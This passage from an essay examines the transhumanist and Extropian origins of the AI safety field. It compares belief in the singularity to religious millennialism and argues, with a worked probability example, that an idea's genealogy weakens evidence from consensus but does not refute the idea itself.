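| Promethean | Individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves by technology | More's principle of Self-Transformation, and cryonics |
| Spontaneous | Markets, which put scattered knowledge in order without a planner | More's essay on spontaneous order, and Hanson's betting markets |
| Scalar | A rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term | Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" |

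Taillandier calls these ideas "heterogeneous and partly conflicting". People who hold the scalar view, and add up interests over a billion years, may have to stop someone from taking a risk that a Promethean considers his own business. They may also want a central planner, but those who favor spontaneous order through markets think no planner can ever know enough. The AI safety field mostly took the scalar view from the old circle, through Bostrom, while effective accelerationism kept the spontaneous one. This split explains why the two camps share so many hopes but agree on so little policy better than a single ideology does.

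Gebru and Torres could answer that groups can share an origin and still disagree about doctrine, as Catholics and Protestants do. Taillandier also places her three types in one family by calling them all liberal. Her evidence counts against treating transhumanism as one doctrine, but it doesn't settle whether the people who held its several doctrines learned them from each other.

### The comparison with religious millennialism

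Millennialism was originally the Christian belief in a thousand-year reign of Christ on earth. Scholars of religion now use the word for any expectation that the world will soon be completely transformed for everyone. Belief in the singularity resembles this. Torres describes transhumanism as a religion that atheists invented for themselves, in which cryonics takes the place of resurrection and AGI is either God or a demon.

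James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, made the comparison in the same 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks that carried Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. He focused less on whether the singularity was a religion than on the mistakes that millennial hopes encourage, such as fatalism, wild optimism and the belief that a chosen few will save everyone. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence, and in 2019 she described both existential hope and existential despair among them. Her method can show how such beliefs feel and what they do for people, but it can't establish whether a machine will take over.

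Some Christians have long believed that human effort gradually builds the millennium, while others have believed that things get worse until God intervenes. Accelerationists are rather like the first group. Yudkowsky is less like the second group than he seems, because he doesn't promise a rescue. He thinks everyone will die unless governments act, and most warnings about nuclear war take the same form.

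It is more useful to compare how people respond when a predicted date passes. Some religious groups have explained the failure away and set a new date. Yudkowsky's early dates for the singularity have passed or been dropped, and a sceptic may fairly count them against him. But forecasters in the field also publish reasons for their dates and revise them when the evidence changes, which makes their forecasts different from prophecies. The AI Futures Project, for example, revised its dates after METR measured the pace at Anthropic.

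### Insiders on a group that was early

People closer to the circle tend to tell a kinder story, in which a small, odd group reached important questions before anyone respectable would consider them. Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of ideas about AI risk while he was running the Singularity Institute. Elise Bohan's 2018 doctoral history of transhumanism treated it as a serious body of thought moving from the fringe to the mainstream, and she later worked at Bostrom's institute. Jon Evans, a novelist and technology journalist, traced the rationalists, effective altruism and part of the background to cryptocurrency back to the Extropians list in *Extropia's Children* (2022), but he also wrote about mental breakdowns and cult-like groups among the rationalists.

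Their best evidence is who subscribed to the mailing list. Besides Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson, the subscribers included Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal for digital money the Bitcoin white paper cites, and Hal Finney, who received the first bitcoin payment. This is a remarkable record for a mailing list where people also discussed ideas as speculative as turning themselves into neutron stars.

People also assembled this record afterwards. The public archive has some 2,000 authors, but the same dozen or so names recur in every history. Extropians also expected things that haven't happened. Yudkowsky feared a war fought with nanotechnology and a lone hacker building an AI in a basement, and the average respondent in 2002 expected the next great upheaval in 2017. A fair test would be to draw predictions at random from the 1996 messages and score them all. Somebody could do this now, because the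 archive has been searchable since March.

Muehlhauser's timeline itself weakens the claim that the group was first, because it includes Turing, Good and Wiener. The Extropians' circle deserves credit instead for creating an institute that kept studying the danger while most academics ignored it. In 1970, Good called for an association to study the danger. Thirty years later Yudkowsky and his donors founded their institute, which soon took the danger as its subject.

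### What an idea's origin can show

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a study of the dispute between AI ethics and alignment researchers, reports that some ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment work. The moral and intellectual objections need separate answers.

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but other chemists tested the idea and found that benzene does have a ring. Similarly, METR's figures on the pace of AI research would be the same if the Extropians had never existed.

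A claim's origin matters when the only evidence for it is that many people believe it. Suppose that ten researchers accept a claim that looked 10 per cent likely beforehand, and that each of them gets such questions right seven times in ten. If all ten worked it out separately, each verdict multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they multiply the odds by about 4,800, which makes the claim more than 99 per cent likely. If nine of them trusted the first, only the first verdict multiplies the odds, and the claim is 21 per cent likely.

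Finding out that people copied a claim from each other removes most of the support their agreement seemed to give it, but doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke. Critics of the AI safety field sometimes mistakenly treat this history as evidence against the field's claims.

Good and Wiener worried about machines beyond human control long before online forums existed, so their agreement with Yudkowsky is some independent evidence for that worry. High estimates of the chance of doom are less independent, because many of the people who give them read the same essays and discuss them on the same sites. Ahmed and her colleagues found that forums, forecasts, careers and prizes in this community reinforce one another. A hundred of these high estimates may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, so it is better to examine the arguments and rely less on how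 many people agree.

Where a belief came from matters more for values than for facts, because no experiment can settle whether 10<sup>30</sup> possible lives ought to outweigh the people now alive. If someone thinks the answer is obviously yes or obviously no mainly because everyone around him does, he has a reason to doubt it.

The field's origins also affect who should set its agenda, and here the charge about moral legitimacy has some force. A small circle of similar people can be right about one danger and still overlook others. Silva adopts Gebru and Torres's genealogy and argues that the humanity this movement hopes to save does not really include Black and marginalised people. Silva's count of how rarely safety papers mention race is better evidence of neglect than the genealogy, and readers can check it without deciding how much Julian Huxley influenced the Extropians.
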